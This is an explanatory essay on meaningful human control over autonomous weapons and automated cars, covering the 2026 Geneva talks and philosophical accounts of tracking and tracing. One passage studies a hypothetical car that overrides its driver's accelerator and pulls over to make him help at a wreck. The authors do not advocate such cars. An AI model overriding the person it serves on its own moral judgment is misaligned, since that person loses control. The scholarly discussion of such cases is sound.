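# Meaningful human control over autonomous systems: from philosophical conditions to decision rules, simulations and evidence from use

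## What meaningful human control is and why it needs specifying

Meaningful human control is the demand that people, not machines, stay in control of what autonomous systems do and stay responsible for it. The phrase began in arguments over weapons. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have since applied it to self-driving cars and other machines that act without waiting for instructions. Most people in these debates accept the demand but agree much less about what it requires.

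Here, an autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task in changing surroundings without a person directing each step. One example is a weapon that "selects and engages" targets, military terms for picking them out and attacking them. A small drone might circle over an area, compare its camera images with stored descriptions of military vehicles, and dive at a vehicle that matches. The soldier who launched it chose the area and the kind of target, but not the specific vehicle or the moment of attack. Similarly, the passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination, and software uses sensor readings to determine when to brake, when to change lanes and what counts as an obstacle.

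Control is hard to attribute when an autonomous system does something nobody chose. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a 2016 crash that killed the driver of a car in autonomous mode. The system had classified a large white truck ahead as part of the sky. No one had decided that the car should hit the truck, yet people had designed the system, sold it and switched it on. The concept of meaningful human control is supposed to help answer questions such as whether any of them controlled what happened, and in what sense.

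### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and soldiers already had terms for the human role. The "loop" is the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the cycle halts until a person responds, as when a weapon proposes a target and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, the cycle runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when a missile-defence system fires at incoming rockets unless an operator stops it. Similarly, a driver is in the loop if the car requires the driver to confirm each lane change, and on the loop if the car changes lanes by itself under the driver's supervision.

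These terms describe where the person sits in the process, but not what the person can know or do from there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow an example from the weapons scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of an operator whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". That operator is in the loop in the strictest sense, since nothing fires unless the button is pressed. But the light carries no information about the target, so the operator has no reason to press on one occasion and hold back on another, and an electrical relay would produce the same attacks.

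A person can also be present but lack meaningful control in less obvious ways. They may be able to influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally. Or they may have real causal power but misjudge what the machine can do, or be unable to respond properly under pressure. A supervisor who can veto any of twenty engagements but has only a few seconds for each is on the loop, yet the veto probably gives them little control. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude such cases. Kerstin Vignard, quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, attributed the phrase's appeal to "control" being more precise than "loop" and less passive than "judgment".

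### Three worries under one phrase

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. That year the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A formal Group of Governmental Experts followed.

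The phrase "meaningful human control" succeeded partly because it united people with different objections to autonomous weapons. Some worry about unlawful harm. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, keep force proportionate and use it only when militarily necessary, and critics doubt that robots of the near future can make such distinctions. Better machines would weaken this objection, because it depends on what machines can do.

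Others, including the Holy See, have held that it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide whether a human being lives or dies, however advanced the machine is. On this view, a weapon that made fewer mistakes than any soldier would still be objectionable.

The remaining worry is the responsibility gap, the philosopher Andreas Matthias's term for a harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Suppose the drone described above destroys an ambulance. The commander launched it in good faith, based on its test results. The programmers could not have foreseen that combination of light, angle and paint. Punishing the drone would make no sense. A state could decree that the commander always answers for the result, and some forms of legal liability, such as strict liability, require little more than a causal link. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention,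 capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that blame without those conditions may be morally unfair and hard to enforce in a tribunal. In its *Statement on Box V* (March 2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told the Geneva experts that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

The three worries call for different remedies. Better target recognition would address the worry about unlawful harm but not the Holy See's objection. Requiring a commander to sign off on every strike might give a court someone to charge, but the gap remains if the commander doesn't understand what the weapon will do. Two governments can therefore both endorse meaningful human control but want different weapons banned.

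### Where the Geneva talks stand

In 2023 the convention's parties told the expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether that instrument would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

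On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its elements, which characterise a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The United Nations transcript of that day's session records the chair explaining that the category depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Under this explanation, a weapon is outside the category if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific targets, for example one particular enemy formation. It is inside if they name only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack, as the circling drone would.

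The elements are looser on the human role. The fullest account of them is in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Under the elements, states should operate these weapons under responsible human command and control. They should suitably limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. The elements also state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

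Governments interpreted this differently within days. Their statements at a preparatory meeting the following week are recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial speech-recognition transcript, so individual words may be wrong. The United States praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment" as a critical advance. Russia agreed that human control matters and added that each state should choose its forms and methods. Panama regretted that there was no guidance on how to apply judgment and control in practice. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Turkey had already stated for the record on 4 September that the text created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

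Participants in these talks have also used other terms for "meaningful human control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* on a consultation in January 2026 says that one delegation asked for a ban on systems that do not allow for "meaningful human control or CAHJC". CAHJC is the draft's term and stands for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, still uses the older phrase, "meaningful human control".

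What to do with the elements was a matter for the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November. The main proposals differed in what the experts should write and how fast. 日本時事新聞 sets them beside the result:

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
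| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft to the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal nature stays open | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that proper use of autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia held that existing humanitarian law already governs these technologies. The seven states replied that the open points called for negotiation rather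 than another round of discussion. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. On 29 October, a General Assembly committee had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the convention's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

The convention works by consensus, though, so one objection can block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the screen showed a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions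 and restrictions was gone. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on talk in the corridors, but the adopted wording, "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", fits the account. JURIST also attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia.

Under the mandate the experts will write a text on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement it, and will consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. In 2028 they are to recommend, again by consensus, what legal form the text should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).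 In 2023 the experts had only to gather elements, whereas they must now write the instrument, which gives the ministry's view some support. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

Besides the legal question, two proposed bans remain unresolved. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and autonomous weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict. The September elements contain neither ban, although the ICRC says the one on unpredictable weapons had wide support.

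### What to build, measure or look for

Even a binding protocol requiring meaningful human control would not resolve Panama's complaint about missing guidance, because engineers might still not know what the requirement meant for their designs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued in 2018 that without a detailed theory of what the phrase means, policy-makers and designers cannot tell which regulations and design guidelines follow from it. They proposed two conditions: tracking, which concerns the system's response to human reasons, and tracing, which concerns the link from its actions back to a person who understands the system.

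Existing proposals conflict in ways that affect what hardware is required. Mark Roorda held that NATO's targeting procedures can preserve meaningful human control, because people plan the operation and choose the means. Peter Asaro, among others, insisted that an operator take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. The circling drone could meet Roorda's standard before it leaves the ground, if the planning was sound. Asaro's standard rules it out unless its makers add a data link and a screen, and a person has time to look. Flight testing can't settle which standard is right, because Roorda and Asaro disagree about what should be tested.

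A designer needs to know whether to build in a pause before each attack, a limit on the area, a clearer display, or all of these. A tester has to choose what to measure, perhaps how often operators reject a wrong target. An investigator of a crash or a strike has to know which records would show that somebody was in control.

Researchers have studied the problem using decision rules, simulations and field evidence. A decision rule specifies an action or a required form of human control for stated conditions, for example "if civilians may be present, wait for approval". Simulations test such rules, or human operators, on an artificial road or battlefield. Field evidence comes from systems in real use and includes crash reports, system logs and military inquiries.

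All of these have to deal with the difference between available and exercised control, which the word "control" tends to hide. Control is available when a person has the means, information and time to change what a system does, and exercised when the person uses that control in a given case. A brake pedal, a veto button and the power to disable a weapon in flight are all forms of available control, and an inspector can check for them before anyone switches the system on. Exercised control is harder to observe. Suppose two operators have the same screen, the same thirty seconds and the same button for rejecting a target. One compares the image with a map, finds no sign of civilians and approves. The other approves because an indicator light came on. Their approvals could look the same in the system's log. A supervisor on the loop is even harder to judge, since someone who watches closely and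 rightly decides not to intervene may leave no more trace than someone who was asleep.

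## The tracking and tracing conditions

The two operators' approvals look the same in the log, but the operators would have acted differently from each other if the evidence had been different. If the map had shown a school beside the target, the operator who checked the map would have rejected the target, while the one who relied on the indicator light would still have approved it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of meaningful human control on differences of this kind, an idea they take from a long philosophical debate about when people are responsible for what they do.

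### Guidance control

Compatibilists hold that a person can be responsible for an action even if genes, upbringing and circumstances fully explain it, provided the right kind of process led to it. They reject both the view that responsibility requires a special power to escape such causes and the view that nobody is ever responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't try to settle the dispute, but compatibilism suits their purpose because, if responsibility doesn't depend on a special human power, handing a decision to a machine doesn't automatically end it.

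The 2018 account starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory, whose central notion is guidance control. It uses this stricter theory because the condition set by early compatibilists such as Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, that a person's own desires caused the action, is too weak. Someone with a serious mental disorder may also act on their own desires.

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, contrasts guidance control with regulative control, which requires that the person could have done something else. Suppose a driver turns right to go home, unaware that a fault would have stopped the car from turning left. She had no regulative control over the direction, but she still guided the car to the right for her own reasons, and it would be fair to blame her if she carelessly hit a cyclist while turning. Fischer holds that responsibility requires only guidance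 control. This matters for machines because veto buttons and off switches give people alternatives, whereas guidance control concerns the process that actually produced the action.

A person has guidance control of an action when it comes from the person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. "Mechanism" here means the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or a phobia. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, spell out what makes one moderately responsive:

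- **Regular receptivity.** There are possible situations in which the same mechanism operates, the person has sufficient reason to act differently, and the person recognises that reason. These situations form an understandable pattern.
- **Weak reactivity.** In at least one such situation, the person also acts differently for that reason.

Their example of receptivity is someone who pays $50 for a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic but would recognise a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy. A buyer who would recognise this at $5 million but not at $6 million would be receptive in a very strange way, so receptivity must also follow an understandable pattern. Reactivity is the ability to act on recognised reasons. An agoraphobic may see someone in the street who needs help, accept that helping is right, and still be unable to leave the house.

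The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This requires them to believe, on appropriate evidence, that their decisions have effects in the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because they knowingly chose a random method. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons very well, but the mechanism isn't their own because another person installed it.

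### From knowledge to tracking

Fischer and Ravizza focused mostly on what happens in one person's mind. With an autonomous system, the process leading to an action also runs through sensors, software and other people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat all of these as parts of one decision-making mechanism. They borrow from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what it means for that larger mechanism to respond to reasons.

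Nozick's problem was that a belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge. Suppose a viewer is watching Roger Federer play Rafael Nadal in a Wimbledon final. While the viewer is on a coffee break, it starts to rain, and the broadcaster switches to a recording of last year's final between the same players. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, concludes that he has won this year's title and turns off the television. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true, and the evidence for it looked good, but that evidence came from last year's match.

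On Nozick's account, a person S knows a proposition P when four conditions hold:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe P.
4. If P were true, S would believe P.

The viewer fails the third condition because the recording would have produced the same belief even if Federer had gone on to lose. The fourth condition adds a requirement even when P is true and S already believes it, because it covers other ways in which P could have been true, such as a longer match or a different final score.

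The last two conditions are subjunctive conditionals, statements about what would happen if something were the case. They are stronger than the "if–then" of elementary logic, which counts as true whenever its first part is false. A weapon that has never flown over children satisfies "if children are present, it reports them" in the elementary sense, even if its camera is broken. It satisfies the subjunctive version only if it would report any children it encountered.

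To apply this to machines, we can replace the believer with a method M that a soldier uses to find out whether children are near a target. M tracks the presence of children when it would indicate them if they were there and would not if they were absent. A thermometer tracks a room's temperature in the same way.

The 2018 account requires a system to track both the facts and people's reasons for acting, and to put those reasons into effect. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a building and the sensors then show children inside. The system should register this change and, if it gives the commander a reason to call off the strike, change its behaviour accordingly. Now suppose the scene stays the same but the commander receives new orders to spare the building. A system with perfect sensors but no way of taking in the new orders would track the facts but not the commander's reasons.

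Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, people have meaningful control over a decision-making system only if it responds, "demonstrably and verifiably", to whichever human moral reasons are relevant in the circumstances. The condition applies however many models, devices or layers of software stand between a person and the final effects. A system that fails it may still be efficient and even serve a worthy goal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such a system to a person acting under a powerful drug or a phobia, whose mind causes the behaviour but doesn't rationally control it.

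Whether something tracks can also depend on who is using it. Their example is a cockpit fuel gauge that always reads ten per cent too high. A crew that knows about the bias can correct for it, so for them the gauge tracks the fuel. A new crew unaware of the bias could run out of fuel.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

The 2018 paper's main illustration of failed tracking is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on the background, because only the wolf photographs in its training data had snow in them. The paper describes the classifier as "unfailingly" right on new pictures until someone shows it a husky in the snow.

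In the real experiment, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light patch at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

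The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Ten of the 27 students said they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs again with explanations showing which parts of each image had led to the answer. After that, only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

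The tracking condition explains what was wrong with the snow classifier. A classifier that tracks wolves would label a wolf "wolf" whether it stood on snow, grass or sand, and would not label a husky "wolf" on any of them. The snow classifier fails on both counts. But on a set of photographs in which every wolf is on snow and no husky is, it would score 100 per cent, the same as a classifier that had learned to tell the animals apart.

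### How reliable, and about what

No real sensor meets Nozick's conditions in every possible situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and don't exclude probabilistic systems. They think people will have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond to count as tracking for a given purpose. They give no figure and expect the threshold to vary with the setting. A care robot, for example, should respond to signs of distress more readily than a robot in a shop.

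A single percentage probably isn't enough as a threshold. Nozick's two conditionals correspond to two kinds of mistake: missing children who are there, and reporting children who aren't. A detector that reports children everywhere never misses any, but it is useless. A commander may well want a much lower rate for one mistake than for the other.

A mechanism that recognises most reasons can still miss the one that matters in a particular case. Todd and Tognazzini raise this problem for guidance control with an imaginary man, Tony, who slaps you in the face. Tony can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he can't recognise yours. His mechanism is still regularly receptive, because regular receptivity doesn't require recognising every reason. So he seems to have guidance control, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't recognise. One repair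 they consider is to require that the agent be able to recognise the reason that is actually present.

A driving system might likewise detect nearly every vehicle it meets but reliably miss white trucks against a bright sky. Its average detection rate would be high, but it would not protect a driver approaching such a truck. A sensible threshold therefore has to apply to each kind of fact that matters, as well as to overall performance.

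### Whose reasons the system tracks

The tracking condition requires that the reasons be human but doesn't specify whose. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control without responding to its operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others, such as designers, programmers or legislators. For example, a car that won't exceed the speed limit frustrates a driver who is late for work, but it responds to the reasons of the legislature that set the limit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an automated car should always comply with the traffic rules and sometimes with unwritten conventions among road users, but perhaps not with one driver's peculiar interpretation of either.

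People can also improve tracking without changing the machine. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control on a road that keeps cyclists in a separate lane, because the road's designers have removed the situations in which the car would fail.

The reasons don't have to be good ones either. A commander might know that a weapon cannot tell civilians from combatants and use it anyway to gain an advantage. The attack would be unlawful, but the weapon does what she wants and responds to the features of the world she cares about, and she is clearly responsible for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon satisfies both of their conditions. On their view, meaningful human control is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable. A slightly odd consequence is that the same weapon could fail the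 tracking condition under a commander who wants to spare civilians and pass it under one who doesn't care.

Whether a system meets the tracking condition depends on which reasons count as relevant. Two people can accept the condition and agree on every fact about a car or a weapon, yet disagree about whether it is under control because they disagree about which reasons it should follow. Philosophers have since disputed how anyone could settle which reasons are relevant.

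### The proximity scale

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, try to organise the range of possible reasons. They start from a model already used in traffic psychology, John Michon's 1985 division of driving into strategical planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvring (when to overtake) and operational control (how far to turn the wheel). Philosophers of action had drawn a similar line between proximal intentions, which concern what to do now, and distal intentions, which belong to longer plans. Michon's model covers only the individual driver. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio extend it to laws and social values, which coordinate people's plans and also give them reasons to act.

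The result is the proximity scale, which orders reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the behaviour in time. Distal reasons are more complex and further away in time, and they usually take effect through more proximal ones. Only the order matters, so even if a vehicle on Mars responded to a steering command from Earth after a delay of 14 minutes, wanting to avoid a crater would still be more proximal than wanting to explore the planet.

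Suppose a car steers right. Several reasons can explain this at once:

| Position on the scale | Reason | Whose reason it typically is |
|---|---|---|
| Most proximal | To steer right | The driver's |
| | To leave the highway | The driver's |
| | To get home and go to bed early | The driver's |
| | To do well at work | The driver's |
| Most distal | To comply with traffic law and protect road users | The government's or society's |

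The scale helps explain what was wrong in the 2016 crash, in which a Tesla Model S hit a truck. The car was very responsive to proximal reasons, so it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But he also had a more distal reason, to arrive safely, and the car could not act on it because its sensors had failed to recognise the truck. It also had no fallback for a driver who had ignored repeated warnings, such as slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio infer that more human intervention doesn't always mean more meaningful human control. A more capable car could have tracked the driver's reasons better, even if he had less to do.

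They also sketch how a car might use the scale when reasons conflict. It would rule out any reason that conflicts with a more distal one, then follow the most proximal of those left. In one example, Lucy is driving home manually in thick fog and means to go straight on, unaware of a wreck in her lane. The car swerves around it because going straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. In another, John sees the wreck and wants to drive past. His car overrides the accelerator, pulls over and tells him to help, because a legal duty to rescue is more distal than his wish to go home.

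Lucy would probably thank her car, but John's case is harder. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not advocating cars like his, and that another policy could give more weight to individual freedom. The scale measures only how distal a reason is, not how good it is, so designers who use it still have to decide which reasons should take priority. Under the two authors' sketched rule, a bad law would override a driver's good reason for breaking it.

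They also answer the objection that no machine understands reasons well enough to sort them. The "system" that has to track reasons includes drivers, road signs, regulations and infrastructure as well as the car, so a person elsewhere in the system may recognise the reasons, or a designer may have done so in advance.

### Tracing

A system can respond well to reasons and still leave nobody fairly responsible for what it does. The second condition addresses this problem. For example, a drunk driver causes a serious accident when he is too impaired to respond to reasons properly. He doesn't meet the conditions for responsibility at that moment, but he did earlier in the evening, when he chose to drink knowing that he would drive and that driving drunk could cause an accident. His responsibility traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, he would have made no such choice,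 and an investigator would look for the person who drugged him.

Tracing depends on knowledge as much as on control. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) begins with two excuses that theorists of responsibility widely accept: that a person couldn't help it, and that a person didn't know what would happen and couldn't have been expected to. Tracing defeats the drunk driver's first excuse by pointing to his choices earlier that evening, but only if he knew then what would happen or could have been expected to know. *The Trouble with Tracing* (Vargas, 2005) argues that many seemingly good examples of tracing fail because the person lacked the necessary knowledge at the earlier time. This problem is likely to be worse for autonomous systems, where the earlier choice may be an engineer's and the harm may come years later in a place the engineer never considered.

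Fischer and Ravizza's own theory separates tracing from ownership. Ownership concerns whether a mechanism is the person's own. Tracing, as Flummer (2016) describes their position in *In Defense of Tracing*, explains how a person can be responsible for an action despite lacking the right kind of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine the two. They take from tracing the link to an earlier moment, and from ownership the requirement that a person understand the mechanism and accept responsibility for it.

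They also have to extend the idea, because the drunk driver example involves only one person. Their example with several people is a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system that can steer it away from other planes. The pilot should check before the flight that the system will allow her to do what she ought to do. If she skips the check and then can't prevent a collision, her responsibility traces back to that omission. But she also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed in a way she couldn't have discovered, responsibility may trace back to that person instead. Designers should build systems that users can realistically check.

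The tracing condition requires that a system's actions be traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must meet both of these requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally, for example by blaming them, because of how the system affects the world and because of their own role.

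Because the condition includes the words "in a position to", an engineer can't escape it by pointing out that she never read the test report on her desk.

The same person must also meet both requirements. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do because they were poorly trained. Between them, the two groups have all the necessary understanding, but no single person has both parts, which creates a responsibility gap. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a civilian version in which a carmaker knows the limits of its driving system but shifts responsibility to drivers through the terms and conditions, while the drivers accept responsibility but trust the car too much.

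This gives Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven a partial answer to the dispute between Roorda, who relied on NATO's targeting procedures, and Asaro, who wanted an operator to start each attack. They agree with Roorda that a person can be in control without being near the attack in time or space, but they doubt that following existing procedures is enough. A commander would need to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law on that particular battlefield, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off in time. A rule that makes her responsible doesn't give her this knowledge. It may not make her feel responsible either, since people who depend heavily on computers for decisions can come to feel less responsible for them.

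Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) state in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* that both conditions come in degrees. A system can track reasons more or less well, and several people can each have some of the relevant skill and moral awareness. The people whose reasons the system tracks need not be the people to whom its actions trace back. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say the theory does not cover how much control someone needs before it is fair to hold them responsible. Engineers have since tried to quantify control itself.

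### What a record of behaviour leaves open

An investigator can look for evidence of tracing in training records, manuals, test reports and interviews, which may show what a commander or an engineer knew, or could have known, before something went wrong.

Tracking is harder to establish because it is a claim about what the system would have done in other situations. Fischer argues similarly that a person's responsiveness to reasons is a dispositional property, so it depends partly on situations that never happened. Just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, the process behind an action may or may not have been responsive to reasons that never came up.

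Suppose the circling drone has flown a hundred missions over empty countryside and destroyed a hundred military vehicles without harming a civilian. We can't tell from the log whether it would have held back or dived anyway if a family had been standing beside one of the vehicles, and more missions over empty countryside wouldn't help us find out.

Records can still count as evidence. An attack on an ambulance would show that the drone failed to respond to an important fact on that occasion, but one failure might not prove that the drone falls below the threshold if the threshold allows some errors. A record from varied conditions is better evidence than one from uniform conditions, just as photographs of huskies in snow reveal more about the snow classifier than any number of photographs of huskies on grass. But varying the scene tests only how the system responds to facts. To test whether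 it responds to reasons, someone would have to keep the scene constant and change what the commander wants or what the rules allow.

Tracking must be demonstrable and verifiable, so someone has to look for evidence of it. They can deliberately change the facts or the reasons and see how the system responds, or they can examine the process that produces its behaviour. The students in *Why Should I Trust You?* examined the process. They saw the same ten answers from the classifier before and after the explanations, but the number of students who mentioned the snow rose from 12 to 25. The experiment was small and the classifier had one crude flaw, while a weapon or a car may have many subtler ones.

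The human parts of the system need the same scrutiny. If every target in a month of operations was proper, an operator who checks the map and one who waits for the light will have the same faultless record. A tester could tell them apart only by showing them a target they ought to reject.

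## Disputes about whose reasons count and what control is for

A tester can show an operator a target that the operator ought to reject, but the people in charge may not want to reject it. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a building that she believes is an ammunition store, but the weapon's camera shows a school. She wants to destroy the building, but the children inside are a reason to spare it. If the weapon has to respond to "her reasons", its designers need to know whether that means what she wants or what she has reason to do.

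### What people want and what they have reason to do

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that "reason" can mean two things. A motivating reason is the reason for which somebody acts. On the philosopher Donald Davidson's account, it consists of a belief and a desire that together cause the action. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of acting, and most philosophers think such considerations are facts, not states of mind. Veluwenkamp's example is Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative reason.

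The distinction applies all along the proximity scale, because people can be mistaken at any distance from the action. A driver may wrongly believe that steering right will take her off the highway, or that getting to bed early will help her career. Much of the literature nevertheless uses "reasons" to mean intentions and plans. Calvert and colleagues, writing about truck platoons, apply the word to any factor that can motivate and explain behaviour.

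Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control requires a system to track normative reasons, not motivating ones. The tracking condition rests on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which has to explain why someone with an irresistible addiction lacks control. The addict responds very well to her motivating reasons: she wants a high, believes the drug will give her one, and takes it. But she can't respond to the fact that her life would go better if she stopped. If tracking meant following motivating reasons, she would count as in control, and Fischer and Ravizza's theory would no longer support the condition.

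The choice of reading matters when a commander doesn't care whether she kills civilians. A weapon that can't tell civilians from combatants may track her motivating reasons, but it fails to track her normative reasons, because the presence of civilians is a reason to hold fire whether or not she cares about them.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that a machine that tracked only normative reasons could be overbearing. A car should probably refuse to drive over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. But if a gambling addict tells it to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund, it seems wrong for the car to refuse, even though the trip is a terrible idea. One remedy is to limit what the car may consider, so that it never evaluates a passenger's choice of destination. Veluwenkamp could also reply that people's freedom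 to make their own mistakes is itself a normative reason. That may well be right, but somebody would still have to decide how much that freedom weighs against the college fund.

In a specification, "carry out the operator's intent" and "respond to the facts that bear on the operator's decision" are therefore different requirements. They may produce the same behaviour until the operator makes a mistake, so distinguishing them requires testing with an operator who has a false belief.

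### If everyone has the same reasons

Normative reasons also cause trouble when investigators want to know who is responsible. Calvert and colleagues hold drivers fully responsible to the extent that a vehicle fully responds to their intentions, so they use tracking to identify the responsible person. Veluwenkamp argues as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
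2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition can't play that part.
4. So the account is incompatible with moral theories on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

An agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone in the same circumstances. If a man should visit a woman in hospital because it would make her happy, a stranger who could make her just as happy has the same reason, but the stranger doesn't have that reason if the man should visit because she is his mother. Classical utilitarianism recognises only agent-neutral reasons. If utilitarianism is true, a car's operator and its designer have the same moral reasons, so finding that the car tracks those reasons doesn't single out either person.

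In support of the first premise, Veluwenkamp imagines a weapon that always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. If it kills someone unjustly, we can't tell from this admirable rule who should answer for the death. He would give up the second premise and let the tracing condition alone assign responsibility. The alternatives look worse. Denying that reasons are agent-neutral would rule out many versions of consequentialism, while returning to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, would separate the account from Fischer and Ravizza's work. Santoni de Sio and colleagues had already allowed that a system may track one person's reasons while its actions trace back to another.

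Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, try to keep the link between tracking and responsibility by appealing to roles. A supervisor has a duty to guide her own students that a passer-by doesn't have, even if the duty ultimately rests on reasons everyone shares. A system that tracks the reasons attached to her role is therefore tracking *her* reasons. As they acknowledge, this answer covers only cases in which someone has such a role. It still suggests a practical rule of writing down a role beside every reason the system must track and listing separately who must answer for the outcome.

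### When reasons leave the choice open

Even a complete list of reasons and their owners may not determine what a system should do. Kozlovski uses the term "reasons underdetermination" for cases where the reasons don't make one of two options better, but don't make them equally good either. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example is a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

Kozlovski also mentions a system that recommends which of two patients should receive an organ. Suppose, using invented figures, that a transplant would give patient A 20 more years of life and patient B 8 more, and that A has waited 6 months and B 30. A doctor who studies both files may conclude that neither patient has the better claim. But the claims aren't equal either. If they were, one more year of expected life for A would settle the matter, and the choice looks just as hard at 21 years as at 20.

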